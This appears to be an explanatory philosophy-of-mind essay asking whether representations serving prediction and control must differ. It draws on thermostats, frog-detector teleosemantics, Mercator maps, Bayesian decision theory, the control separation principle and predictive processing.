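# Must Representations Built for Different Purposes Differ? Prediction, Control and How to Read Them

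## What a representation is and how two of them can differ

A representation is a state or structure that a system uses because it stands for something else. Maps, blueprints and thermometer readings are everyday examples. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain behaviour by positing representations in the brain, and AI researchers often describe what a trained network has learned in terms of representations. Two of the most common uses of representations are prediction, which means working out what a system will do, and control, which means getting the system to do what somebody wants. Philosophers disagree about whether a representation that is good for predicting a system must differ from one that is good for controlling it. The answer matters to anyone trying to work out what a state in a brain or a machine represents.

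### One house, two devices

Suppose a house has two devices. A forecaster, perhaps a small computer program, predicts how warm the living room will be tomorrow afternoon if the heating stays off. A thermostat on the living-room wall keeps the room at 20 degrees Celsius by switching a furnace on and off.

The forecaster has to work out how much heat the house will gain and lose. For that it needs tomorrow's weather, a figure for the insulation, and some idea of who will be at home, since people give off heat and open doors. The thermostat needs far less information. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes its cycle. When the temperature falls a little below the setting, the thermostat opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the room warms until it is a little above the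 setting. Then the thermostat shuts the valve and the room cools until the cycle starts again. Cold weather makes the furnace run for longer and good insulation slows the cooling, but the thermostat has no state that represents either.

| Fact about the house | Forecaster (heating off) | Thermostat (set to 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room temperature now | Needs a figure to start from | Needs only "above 20" or "below 20" |
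| Tomorrow's weather | Needs it | Ignores it |
| Insulation | Needs it | Ignores it |
| People at home, open doors | Needs them | Ignores them |
| Temperature somebody wants | Ignores it | Needs it |

The thermostat can work without information about the weather partly because whoever chose the furnace had to consider how cold the winters get and how much heat the walls lose. As the Pearson chapter points out, the furnace has to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day.

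The forecaster is a predictive process, so its success depends on how well it forecasts a system. The thermostat is a control process, so its success depends on how well it brings a system to a wanted state or keeps it there. The two processes can tolerate different mistakes. If the temperature sensor reads 30 when the room is really at 24, the thermostat still correctly leaves the furnace off, but a forecaster that starts from 30 begins with an error of six degrees.

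Real controllers sometimes predict. Some newer thermostats learn when people are likely to be home and choose the setting accordingly, and the Pearson chapter describes power stations where engineers feed the known daily cycle of electricity demand forward to the boiler controller so that it can raise steam early. Such controllers need to register occupancy or the time of day. The short list in the thermostat's column therefore applies to one simple way of controlling a house, not to control in general.

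### Open and closed loops

Feedback makes the short list possible. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to another control textbook, defines a closed loop as a set of systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the next, and an open loop as one where that cycle is broken. A furnace on a timer runs open loop because the room's temperature doesn't affect it. A thermostat closes the loop by turning the furnace on and off according to that temperature.

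The Pearson chapter puts numbers on the difference with a car's cruise control. In its simplified car, one degree of throttle is worth 10 miles per hour and each 1% of uphill slope costs 5. Writing *y* for the speed, *u* for the throttle angle and *w* for the slope,

*y* = 10(*u* − 0.5*w*).

An open-loop controller takes the speed the driver wants, *r*, and sets the throttle to *r*/10. The car then travels at *r* − 5*w*, so a driver who asks for 65 gets 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to 10(*r* − *y*), ten times the current shortfall. Solving the two equations together gives

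*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101.

The same hill now slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour, a reduction by a factor of 101. But on level ground the car runs at about 64.4 miles per hour when the driver asked for 65. Feedback can also make a system unstable, and it lets sensor noise affect the system's behaviour.

The open-loop controller depends on one fact about the car, that each degree of throttle adds 10 miles per hour. If the engine weakens by 10 percent, the car runs 10 percent too slow. The same change slows the closed-loop car by less than 0.1 miles per hour. Its controller can therefore be badly wrong about the engine and still keep the car close to the right speed, though whether such a controller contains a model of what it controls is disputed.

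The information a forecaster needs also depends on whether the system it forecasts is running open loop or closed loop. With the heating off, it needs information about the weather, the walls and the people inside. With the thermostat on, the best forecast for tomorrow afternoon is about 20 degrees, the temperature set on the dial, provided the furnace can keep up.

### Vehicle, content and consumer

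A representation's vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries it. On a map the vehicle is ink, in a brain it may be a pattern of firing across a group of neurons, and in an electronic thermostat it is a voltage that rises and falls with air temperature. The representation's content is the claim or demand that the vehicle carries, and it determines when the representation is correct or satisfied. The same voltage in a car might carry content about oil pressure or no content at all.

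A representation also needs something to use it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tree rings. An onlooker can work out a tree's age by counting them, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. The process that creates a representation is its producer, and the process that uses it is its consumer. In the thermostat, the sensor is the producer and the switch that works the gas valve is the consumer. A representation's purpose may come from design, training, evolution or simply how somebody uses it.

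A representation's content is harder to pin down than its vehicle. The Pearson chapter imagines a thermostat set to 68°F (20°C) near a roaring fireplace, while someone in the study is uncomfortably cold. The reading is correct if it is about the air beside the thermostat, but wrong if it is about the house. The voltage is the same either way, so even a perfect circuit diagram would not settle which one the reading is about. We would need some other basis for deciding, and the device's purpose is one possibility.

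Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "representation". In *Intro to the Symposium*, on a collection of papers about representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon note a "marked lack of agreement" about what the word means and how scientists should use it. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, finds near consensus that representations stand in for something else, but no settled account of what standing in requires.

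### Direction of fit

Many thermostats display two numbers: a reading of the room's temperature and a set-point, which is the temperature somebody has asked for. If the reading is 17 when the room is at 19, the reading is wrong and the sensor needs repair. If the set-point is 20 when the room is at 19, nothing is wrong with the set-point, and the room needs to be warmed.

Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. The reading has descriptive content, which concerns how things are and can be true or false, while the set-point has directive content, which concerns what is to be done and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Beliefs and desires are the usual human examples. Elizabeth Anscombe drew the contrast with a shopping list. If a man has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If a detective following him to record what he buys writes down butter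 when he bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

An old engineers' story in the Pearson chapter illustrates the same point. A new worker at a nitroglycerin factory had orders to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. During an inspection, the supervisor realised that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap to bring the reading down to 300. They got out just before the explosion. The order was meant to keep the batch cool, but the worker had cooled only the thermometer, which was supposed to track the batch's temperature.

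A single representation can both describe the world and direct action. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called these pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in a children's book. One of her examples is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and directs other bees there.

Deciding when a directive state is a representation at all is harder, because many things cause effects without representing them. Ward's test is whether the state can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner passes, since it might lead someone to a grocery shop, a neighbour's door or the garden. The heart fails because it can move nutrients around the body only by contracting. Ward also doubts that the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, contains directive representations, because its arms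 can move the valve in only one way. An ordinary thermostat, which can only open and close a valve, also seems to fail, while a system that could heat, cool or lower the blinds to reach 20 degrees would have a better claim. The thermostat is a convenient example because its reading and setting are easy to see, but philosophers consider it a borderline case of something that represents.

### Content, aspect and form

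Two representations of one system can differ only in content. When a room is at 20 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, the thermostat displays the same digits twice, both about the room's temperature, but one number is a description and the other is a directive.

Two representations can also differ in aspect, meaning which features of a domain each one distinguishes. Bobrow (1975), in *Dimensions of Representation*, treats every representation as a "selective mapping of aspects of the world" and compares an aerial photograph with a map. The photograph shows every object in view that is large enough for the lens to resolve, while the map shows only what the mapmaker chose to include. Only the aspect differs between two street maps in the same style and at the same scale if one marks bus routes and the other marks water mains.

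Strictly, maps that cover different features make different claims, so a change of aspect always changes the content somewhat. But the bus map and the water map do not contradict each other, and both describe. It helps to reserve "a difference in content" for cases where two representations make different claims about the same features, or where one describes what the other directs.

Form, which many philosophers call format, is how a representation is laid out. It determines which operations on the representation are possible and which take little computation. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Herbert Simon uses a puzzle to show how the same information can take different forms. ABCD is a rectangle twice as long as it is high. E is the midpoint of the long side AB, and F is the midpoint of the opposite side CD. Does the line EF cross the diagonal AC inside the rectangle? One person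 could write this information as sentences and use the axioms of geometry to prove that the lines cross. Another could use coordinates. With D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), EF is the line *x* = 1 and AC is the line *y* = 1 − *x*/2, so they meet at (1, ½). A third could draw the figure and see that the lines cross.

Simon calls these representations informationally equivalent, meaning that each can be constructed from the others without loss. They are not computationally equivalent, because extracting the same answer takes very different amounts of work. Most people find it hardest to extract from the proof and easiest from the drawing. Informational equivalence is also a test of whether two representations differ *only* in form. A flat line drawing of a cube and a mental picture of the cube in depth fail this test, because the drawing fits two different cubes, each with a different face at the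 front, so nobody can recover the mental picture from the drawing alone.

*Definition of Representation by Marr* reproduces a passage in which the vision scientist David Marr wrote that a representation makes certain information explicit but pushes other information into the background, where it "may be quite hard to recover". Bobrow's examples illustrate this. One stores a picture of a black square as a table of ones and zeros, so finding the square's size requires counting cells. Another stores the square's size, colour and orientation in a short entry linked to a point on a grid. The size can then be read directly, but the grid does not mark how far an object extends, so a program could move two objects to neighbouring points without any sign that they would overlap in the world.

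### Can, tend to, must

The forecaster and the thermostat show that different purposes *can* produce different representations. A stronger claim is that different purposes *tend to* produce them, so that systems shaped for prediction, whether by engineers or by evolution, would usually have different representations from systems shaped for control. Evidence for this claim has to come from many cases. The strongest claim is that different purposes *must* produce different representations, and a single counterexample would refute it.

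The claim that representations built for different purposes must differ needs a stated condition, because it is false if nothing limits the device. A computer with enough memory to store the weather, the insulation, the people at home, the room temperature and the set-point can use the same information both to make the forecast and to control the furnace. To control the furnace, it only has to compare the room temperature with the set-point.

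Limited capacity is one condition under which different purposes can require different representations. Suppose the device can store only one yes-or-no fact. To run the furnace, it has to store whether the room is below 20 degrees. To forecast tomorrow's weather, it might be more useful to store whether a cold front is coming. If a cold front is equally likely whether the room is above or below 20 degrees, no single fact will serve both purposes well. The representations must then differ in aspect, but not necessarily in form, since the same kind of switch could store either fact.

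A fixed medium is another condition, and it can have the opposite effect. No flat map of the world can keep both angles and relative areas right everywhere, so a navigator who needs true angles and a geographer comparing the sizes of countries need different maps. A cartographer can compute either map from the other, so the flat medium forces them to differ in form but not in information. Much of the argument over prediction and control depends on which conditions like these hold for which systems, and which kind of difference follows from them.

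Whether representations built for different purposes must differ also depends on whether a designer, or evolution, comes closer to producing a minimal representation or a general-purpose model. A minimal representation keeps only the distinctions that its purpose needs, as when a thermostat registers only whether the temperature is "above" or "below" a set point. A general-purpose model serves many purposes, including some that nobody had in mind when building it. For example, a homeowner could use a detailed physical simulation of the house to forecast the temperature, to run the furnace, or years later to find out whether a new window would cause damp.

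One view is that purpose determines what a representation describes or prescribes, which features it keeps and how it arranges them, so a forecaster and a controller must have different representations. The opposing view is that one accurate model of a system can serve every purpose, and people or machines differ only in how they use it. A middle view is that purpose determines a representation's content but not its form.

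## The view that purpose settles what is represented and how

The best-developed argument that purpose determines content starts with the consumer, the process that uses a representation. Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other vervets run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. David Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* that these responses determine what the calls represent. On his view, a call is true when the circumstances are ones in which the listeners' response helps them survive. Running up a tree is a good response to a leopard, so the call that sends monkeys up trees is about leopards.

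### The frog's fly detector

Ruth Millikan built this idea into a general theory. In this theory, a thing's proper function is roughly what earlier copies of it did that explains why copies still exist. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which animals still have because it sometimes keeps foreign matter out of the eye. That remains its function even if most blinks achieve nothing. The content of a descriptive representation is whatever has to be true for its consumer, the system that uses it, to perform its own proper function in the normal way, meaning the way that explains why the consumer still exists.

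The standard test case is a frog that feeds by shooting out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that fires the tongue uses it. Philosophers have defended at least three accounts of what the signal represents, which differ on when the frog has made a mistake.

| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means "fly" | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
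| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet that somebody flicks past | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand (some brain-damaged frogs do this) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Millikan holds that the signal that makes a frog shoot out its tongue represents frog food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the reasoning. Frogs still have the tongue-firing mechanism because it got food into their ancestors, so its function is to provide food. It succeeded only when the signal coincided with food at that place and time. It didn't matter whether the food was a fly or a beetle, and a pellet would not have fed the frog. Light on the retina doesn't feed a frog either, so on this view the signal represents something in the world rather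 than in the eye.

Many other things had to be true as well, such as the frog having oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that oxygen is there whether or not the signal fires, and that only conditions specific to the signal belong in its content. Infected flies are a harder case, since eating one might have killed the frog. Karen Neander objected that Millikan's theory therefore makes the signal mean something absurdly specific, such as "food that is not infected, with no crow standing nearby". Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of signalling their absence. This reply is reasonable, but it lets the producer's abilities limit the content, and in Neander's own theory those abilities largely determine it.

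Neander asks what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. Size, darkness and movement affect it but nutritional value does not, and natural selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. She concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet wastes effort but misperceives nothing. Light from the object also affects the eye, but frogs evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, so Neander counts the object as what the signal represents.

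Neander's case depends partly on mainstream theories of vision, which hold that a visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents deeper properties such as being edible. On Millikan's reading, the frog's signal represents only the deeper property. Work on toads favours Neander. *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (2010) reports that toads tell prey from non-prey by how the stimulus is laid out in space and time. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* finds that, for signals between animals, contents based on benefit alone also differ from those that ethologists ascribe when they explain behaviour.

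Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to make the same objection. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the implication, but Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state means "red".

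Both theories derive content from function, but only Millikan's makes content depend directly on what the consumer is trying to achieve. Imagine a second species with the same eyes as the frog, whose members jump away from small, dark, moving things because in their pond such things sting. Millikan would say the signal means "food" in the frog and "danger" in the other species, while Neander would say it means "small, dark, moving thing" in both. In Neander's theory, purpose explains why the eye evolved to pick out small dark things and not large pale ones. But that concerns aspect, and two species with different uses for the same features could share a representation of them.

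The dispute is far from over. Bergman suggests accepting that some representations have no fully determinate content, much as a vague word has no sharp boundary. Robert Cummins, whose work Millikan reviews in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2021), rejects all theories that derive content from use.

### Describing and directing at once

Millikan treats directive content separately. A representation is directive if its proper function is to guide its users to bring about the state of affairs it represents, as a blueprint guides builders. A hen's food call has the function of bringing chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here now and eat". It can perform that function only if there is food, so it also means "here's food now". The call is therefore both directive and descriptive, which makes it a pushmi-pullyu representation, like the bee's dance.

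The call probably sets the chicks running directly, without their forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat and concluding that they should run. Millikan thinks that such representations are more primitive than either pure descriptions or pure directives. A goal and the facts about how to reach it are useful to an animal only together, so an animal that stores them separately must combine them by inference. A chick responding to a call doesn't need to do this. Evolution also tends to turn one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones. So Millikan expects beliefs, which specialise in facts, and desires, which specialise in goals, to have come later. This seems plausible, but the argument rests on simplicity, not on evidence about which came first.

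People may still use pushmi-pullyu representations. Millikan's main candidate is intentions. Someone who intends to visit Leeds on Friday can use that same mental state to decide to buy a train ticket and to predict that they will be away, and so turn down lunch at home that day. A second copy of the plan, just for prediction, would waste space. Some sentences seem to work the same way. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the members both expect the meeting to end and act to end it.

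These examples make it hard to use Millikan's theory to show that prediction and control *must* have different representations. The intention does both jobs with the same content. Millikan's account of belief raises a similar problem. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help Millikan stay dry or work out whether Susan returned the umbrella, and both uses require an umbrella to be in the closet. The theory makes content depend on what consumers need to be true, but consumers with very different jobs can need the same thing to be true.

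Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's theory has a further problem, because its core implies that *all* representations are pushmi-pullyu if simple ones are. If a state has content only because some consumer responds to it in a useful way, it is hard to find a state that describes without also directing that response. If all representations are pushmi-pullyu, then evolution has produced no pure beliefs or desires, and a forecaster's representations are partly directive too.

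Some states direct behaviour without representing anything. Ward's test is whether a state can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movement, passes this test. When the state occurs, the monkey grasps something, but the movements vary with the hand's starting position and with how slippery or awkwardly shaped the object is. A motor neuron in the spinal cord can only make its muscle contract. Ward calls this a trigger. We can explain what a trigger does by describing causes and effects, and adding that it "represents" a contraction explains nothing further. To explain what the premotor state does, we need to mention grasping, because grasping stays the same while the movements change.

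The state only has to be *able* to work in several ways. If a monkey always grasped with the same fingers but would switch to others after an injury, the state would still meet this condition. The state must also make a specific contribution to the outcome, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. States of the cerebellum that keep us balanced help us throw a ball, but they also help with nearly everything else we do, so Ward denies that they represent throwing.

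An obvious objection is that anything has several behaviours if you count finely enough. A heart, for example, can beat at 80 or 90 beats per minute. Ward offers two replies and admits that both have drawbacks. Scientists could decide which differences matter for the explanation they want, but then whether something is a representation depends on who is explaining it. Or two behaviours could count as different only if the consumer treats them as different, though we would then need an account of when a consumer does that.

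In another tradition, going back to David Lewis's work on signalling, a signal is *more* directive the more rigidly its receiver responds. Lewis and his successors assume that the signal is already a representation and ask what kind of content it has, so their view is less opposed to Ward's than it looks. The two views are compatible if the outcome is fixed while the movements vary. A bee's dance, for example, sends other bees to the same flowers whatever the wind, though they have to fly differently to get there.

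If Ward is right, many control processes have only triggers and no directive representations. Comparing what they represent with what a forecaster represents would then mean comparing sensor readings, which are descriptive in both cases.

### Models that are good enough for a job

Another argument that purpose matters comes from scientific models. It mainly concerns aspect, because every model leaves things out and we need a way to choose which. *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* (Pesonen, 2026) takes up an answer from the philosophers of science Wendy Parker and Ronald Giere, who hold that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose, and not by accuracy alone. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a model represents something without saying who is using it and what for. In Pesonen's example, someone arranges a saltshaker,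 a pepper mill and a mug on a table to show where three Lithuanian cities are, and the pepper mill represents Kaunas during that conversation but at almost no other time.

A false model can be exactly what somebody needs. Pesonen mentions the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe a population of prey, *x*, and a population of predators, *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *dy*

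In Vito Volterra's equations, prey breed at rate *a* and predators die at rate *d*, while *b* and *c* describe what happens when they meet. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of *d*/*c* for the prey and *a*/*b* for the predators. If fishing removes both at rate *h*, the averages become (*d* + *h*)/*c* and (*a* − *h*)/*b*, so fishing raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. Volterra used this result to explain why predatory fish made up more of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, when people fished less. The equations ignore weather, migration and the ages of the fish, so they would probably forecast next year's catch badly.

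Pesonen extends this account to mental models, the flexible bodies of knowledge that people use to imagine and plan. People acquire these models by pursuing goals, and the models represent only the aspects of the environment that matter for the task. Pesonen concludes that the brain does not encode a given thing in exactly the same way across contexts. If so, purpose would shape which aspects are represented and perhaps the form of the representation as well. But this is an argument by analogy, and Pesonen acknowledges a gap in it. A diner can declare that the pepper mill is Kaunas, but there is no one inside the brain to declare what a mental model represents. Pesonen hopes that learning by interaction can take the place of such declarations.

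Pesonen and Millikan both think use is important, but they disagree about truth. Millikan wants to explain what makes a belief true or false. Pesonen wants to stop treating truth conditions as the basis of mental content, and thinks how accurate a model needs to be depends on what it is used for. But Pesonen concedes that a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial conclusions without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure.

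In *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, Chakravartty (2009) contrasts functional theories, which emphasise what people do with a representation, with informational theories, which emphasise an objective relation between the representation and its target, usually some kind of similarity. Functionalists point out that similarity is not enough, because any two things are similar in countless ways and most pairs of things do not represent each other. Chakravartty agrees, but argues that scientific representation still requires similarity. If a model resembled its target in no relevant respect, it would be a miracle if anyone could draw correct conclusions from the model.

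Chakravartty reconciles the two sides by arguing that they answer different questions. Informational theories explain what a representation is, and so how it gives us knowledge, while functional theories explain the activity of representing, and so what that knowledge is for. A person's intentions determine which similarities are relevant, but whether those similarities exist depends on the world. In the fish example, Volterra's question made the effect of fishing on averages relevant, but it had no influence on whether real fish behaved as his model did.

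This seems right about scientific models, and it weakens the purpose view without refuting it. Purpose can still determine which aspects a model needs, but two people who care about the same aspect have no reason to want different claims about it just because their purposes differ. Chakravartty's account relies on people who have intentions and know the relevant conventions, so we can't use it to work out which similarities matter to a frog.

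Chakravartty also quotes Nelson Goodman's example of a realistic painting and a second version with the perspective reversed and every colour replaced by its complement. The two paintings are informationally equivalent in Simon's sense, but most of us would find the first much easier to read. If the purpose is to be easy to read, that favours the first form without ruling out the second.

### Why no flat map keeps both angles and areas

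Flat maps of the world are the best example of how different purposes can require different forms, because navigators and geographers need different ones. A navigator with a compass wants to draw a straight line between two ports, measure its angle and hold that bearing all the way.

Gerardus Mercator published his map for sailors in 1569. It shows the meridians, the lines that meet at the poles on a globe, as parallel vertical lines. The circle of latitude at 60° is half as long as the equator, because the cosine of 60° is ½, but the map shows them at the same length. Everything at that latitude therefore appears twice as wide as it would at the equator.

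Stretching the map only from east to west would distort angles, so a course due north-east would look closer to due east. Mercator therefore stretched the map by the same factor from north to south. At 60 degrees, lengths double in both directions, which keeps angles correct but makes areas four times too large. In general, lengths grow by a factor of 1/cos(latitude) and areas by the square of that. This is why Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is some 14 times larger.

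A cartographer who wants correct areas can instead halve the heights at 60 degrees latitude to make up for the doubled widths. This distorts the angles, so a course of 45 degrees from north appears on the map at about 76 degrees.

Could some cleverer flat map get both right? Suppose one did.

- Since it keeps angles, a tiny square on the ground must stay a square on the map. So at any given point, the map stretches equally in every direction.
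- Since it keeps relative areas, all these tiny squares must grow or shrink by the same factor, wherever they are. So the amount of stretching is the same at every point.
- The map therefore has a single scale everywhere, and every length on it is correct.
- Now take the circle of latitude at 60 degrees north. Along the ground, it is about 3,336 km from the North Pole and about 20,015 km around. On the map it has to become a flat circle with a radius of 3,336 km to scale. But a flat circle of that radius is 2π × 3,336, or about 20,960 km, around.

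The same line can't have both lengths, so no such map exists. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved the general result behind this in 1827, and it applies to any patch of a sphere, however small.

The conflict between purposes matters only when the mapped area is large or the required accuracy is extreme. For a city 10 km in radius, the circumference measured on the Earth's curved surface differs from that of a flat circle by less than 3 centimetres, so one street map will do for both a taxi driver and a tax assessor.

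It also depends on the map being flat. A globe preserves both angles and relative areas, but at a scale of one to a million it would be almost 13 metres across, too big for most ships' cabins. A table of latitudes and longitudes takes up much less room, and someone with the right formulas can calculate both compass bearings and areas from it. So the sailor's and the geographer's purposes do not by themselves require different representations, but they do if each person needs to read the answer directly from a flat sheet covering much of the world.

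A defender of the purpose view can fairly reply that everyone must use some medium, and that a table of coordinates only moves the difficulty from the paper to the reader. Working out a bearing from a table would have been slow and error-prone for a sixteenth-century sailor with a ruler, though a phone can do it in a fraction of a second.

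## The view that one model can serve every purpose

People who think one model can serve every purpose generalise from cases like the table of coordinates. They believe that a model should record how things are as accurately as possible, and that goals belong in a separate part of the system that uses the model.

### Beliefs and goals in decision theory

Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty, builds in this separation. An agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. It also assigns a utility to each outcome, a number for how good that outcome would be. It then picks the act *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

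sum over all states *s* of P(*s* given the evidence) × U(*a*, *s*)

The probabilities P do not depend on the utilities U. Suppose the chance of frost tonight is 30%. A gardener can cover some tomatoes for £5 of trouble or risk losing £40 worth of plants. Leaving them uncovered has an expected loss of 30% of £40, or £12, so the gardener should cover them. The local council can grit a road for £500 or risk £1,000 of damage from accidents. Leaving the road ungritted has an expected loss of £300, so the council should not grit it. The gardener and the council can use the same forecast even though they have different aims and make different choices.

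Letting a goal affect the forecast would cause problems. A gardener who dreads losing the tomatoes might inflate the chance of frost to 60%. The formula already counts the loss of the tomatoes in U, so inflating the probability would count it twice. The higher figure would not harm the tomatoes, but a council that relied on it would spend £500 to avoid an expected loss of £300.

The formula does not determine which states P should cover. A forecast that covers only frost and no frost is no use to someone worried about wind, so one set of beliefs can serve every goal only if it includes all the distinctions those goals require. No single goal requires all of P, however. The gardener should cover the tomatoes whenever the chance of frost is above 12.5%, because the expected loss then exceeds £5. A gardener who never faced any other decision could store only whether the chance is above 12.5%.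 The council, for its own decision, would need to know whether it is above 50%.

### Estimating first, then controlling

A theorem in control engineering makes the same separation for machines that repeatedly act on noisy measurements. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), the problems of estimating a system's state and controlling it "can be decoupled in certain cases". In those cases, an engineer can get an optimal design by building the best estimator without knowing what the controller is for, building the best controller as if the true state were known, and connecting the two.

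For example, suppose an estimator predicts that a heated room is at 18 degrees, with an error variance of 1, and then a thermometer with an error variance of 3 reads 20. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such problems, moves the estimate 1/(1 + 3) of the way from the prediction to the reading, which gives 18.5 degrees. This calculation uses only the two temperatures and their error variances, so it doesn't depend on comfort or fuel bills.

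Now the controller has to decide how many degrees of warmth, *u*, to add. Say the household wants 20 degrees and its cost is the squared distance from 20 plus *r* times *u*², where *r* is large if fuel is expensive. If the estimate is *m* and its remaining error variance is *s*², the expected cost is

(*m* + *u* − 20)² + *s*² + *ru*²

The uncertainty *s*² adds the same amount to the cost whatever *u* is. The best choice is therefore *u* = (20 − *m*)/(1 + *r*), which depends on the estimate but not on its uncertainty. With the same estimate of *m* = 18.5, a household with *r* = 0.5 adds 1 degree and a thriftier one with *r* = 2 adds half a degree.

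When the controller has many decisions to make, the result also requires that heating the room now does not make later estimates any better or worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that in the standard case, the controller's actions do not affect how the estimator's error variance changes over time. The expected cost then splits into a part that no controller can affect and a squared term that measures how far the controller departs from the rule it would follow if it could measure the true state directly. The controller therefore does best by applying that rule to the estimate.

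Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, list five conditions for the separation principle:

- The system and its sensors are linear, so that doubling a cause doubles its effect.
- The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve.
- The designer knows how large the noise is.
- The costs are quadratic, like the squared terms above.
- The estimator knows everything that acts on the system, including the controller's own commands.

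This list is a little too strict, since *Redux* extends the principle to more general kinds of noise. The last condition means that the estimator needs information from the controller about whether the heating came on, but not about why.

### Where the separation breaks down

In nonlinear systems, a single best estimate may be useless. For example, a robot may have to drive through a doorway that is equally likely to be one metre to its left or one metre to its right. The average of the two positions is straight ahead, where there is a wall. The robot needs both possibilities and their probabilities. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, describes a more general form of separation in which the estimator passes on a whole probability distribution and the controller uses it to choose an action. This restores the division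 of labour between estimator and controller, but Kreidl notes that finding the best strategy usually takes too much computation to be practical.

The separation principle also fails when actions gather information. Kreidl's example is a doctor who can treat a patient at once or order a blood test first. Treatment and delay may both be risky, so the doctor has to weigh how each action would affect the patient against what the doctor would learn from it.

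Sometimes the action that looks best for the system destroys the information the controller needs next. Suppose the heater interferes with the thermometer, so that the signal shrinks to (1 − *u*) times its normal strength. The household that adds 1 degree then gets only noise, while the thriftier one still gets half the signal. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed systems of this kind in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*. They proved that if the standard command exactly cancels the signal, and the sensor is otherwise accurate enough, the standard command is a local *maximum* of the total cost. Adding slightly more or slightly less heat would reduce this cost, because some of the signal would then reach the controller.

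*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives a case in which one of the controls doesn't move the system, and the objective penalizes its use. The standard controller therefore doesn't use it. But without it the sensors pick up nothing, so the controller runs open loop, without feedback.

These failures damage the one-model view less than they seem to. Sattar and colleagues also show that the Kalman filter remains the best estimator of the state, given the commands and readings it has received. A controller's goals affect which evidence it should collect, but they are no reason for two controllers with the same evidence to estimate the temperature differently. In practice, the controllers will often have different evidence, so their models will differ anyway. All of this assumes that the model of the system is correct, and an engineer who must use an incorrect one may care about different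 errors for different jobs.

### One model for seeing and moving

Predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, goes further by removing the separate controller. In these theories, the brain has a generative model that predicts incoming sensory signals. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can reduce the error by revising the model, which is perception, or by changing the world until the prediction comes true, which is action.

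Baltieri and Buckley describe how this is supposed to work for movement. The brain predicts what the body would feel like if the movement were under way, and simple reflexes move the muscles until the sensations match, without detailed commands from the brain. To raise an arm that is hanging down, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm. This prediction doesn't match what the arm feels, and the reflexes remove the error by lifting the arm.

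The separation principle requires the estimator to receive a copy of each motor command, and in such a system it receives none. Baltieri and Buckley argue that a brain might roughly satisfy the principle's other four conditions but not this one, because the copy is either there or not. They conclude that perception and action are not separate modules. Their argument depends on the brain doing without such copies. Neuroscientists have known for decades that information flows from motor to sensory areas, but they still disagree about what that information contains.

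Predictive processing is an odd fit for the view that purpose should stay out of the model. In decision theory, the model represents what is likely and the utilities represent what is good, but in predictive processing the predictions represent both. In Baltieri and Buckley's example, a fish's model treats being in water as unsurprising and being out of it as surprising, which helps to keep the fish in water. A fisherman should not use that model to estimate how likely the fish is to end up on deck. Similarly, the prediction that a hanging arm is raised is false until the arm moves. One model can serve both perception and action here partly because it contains the animal's goals, and an animal with different goals would need a different model.

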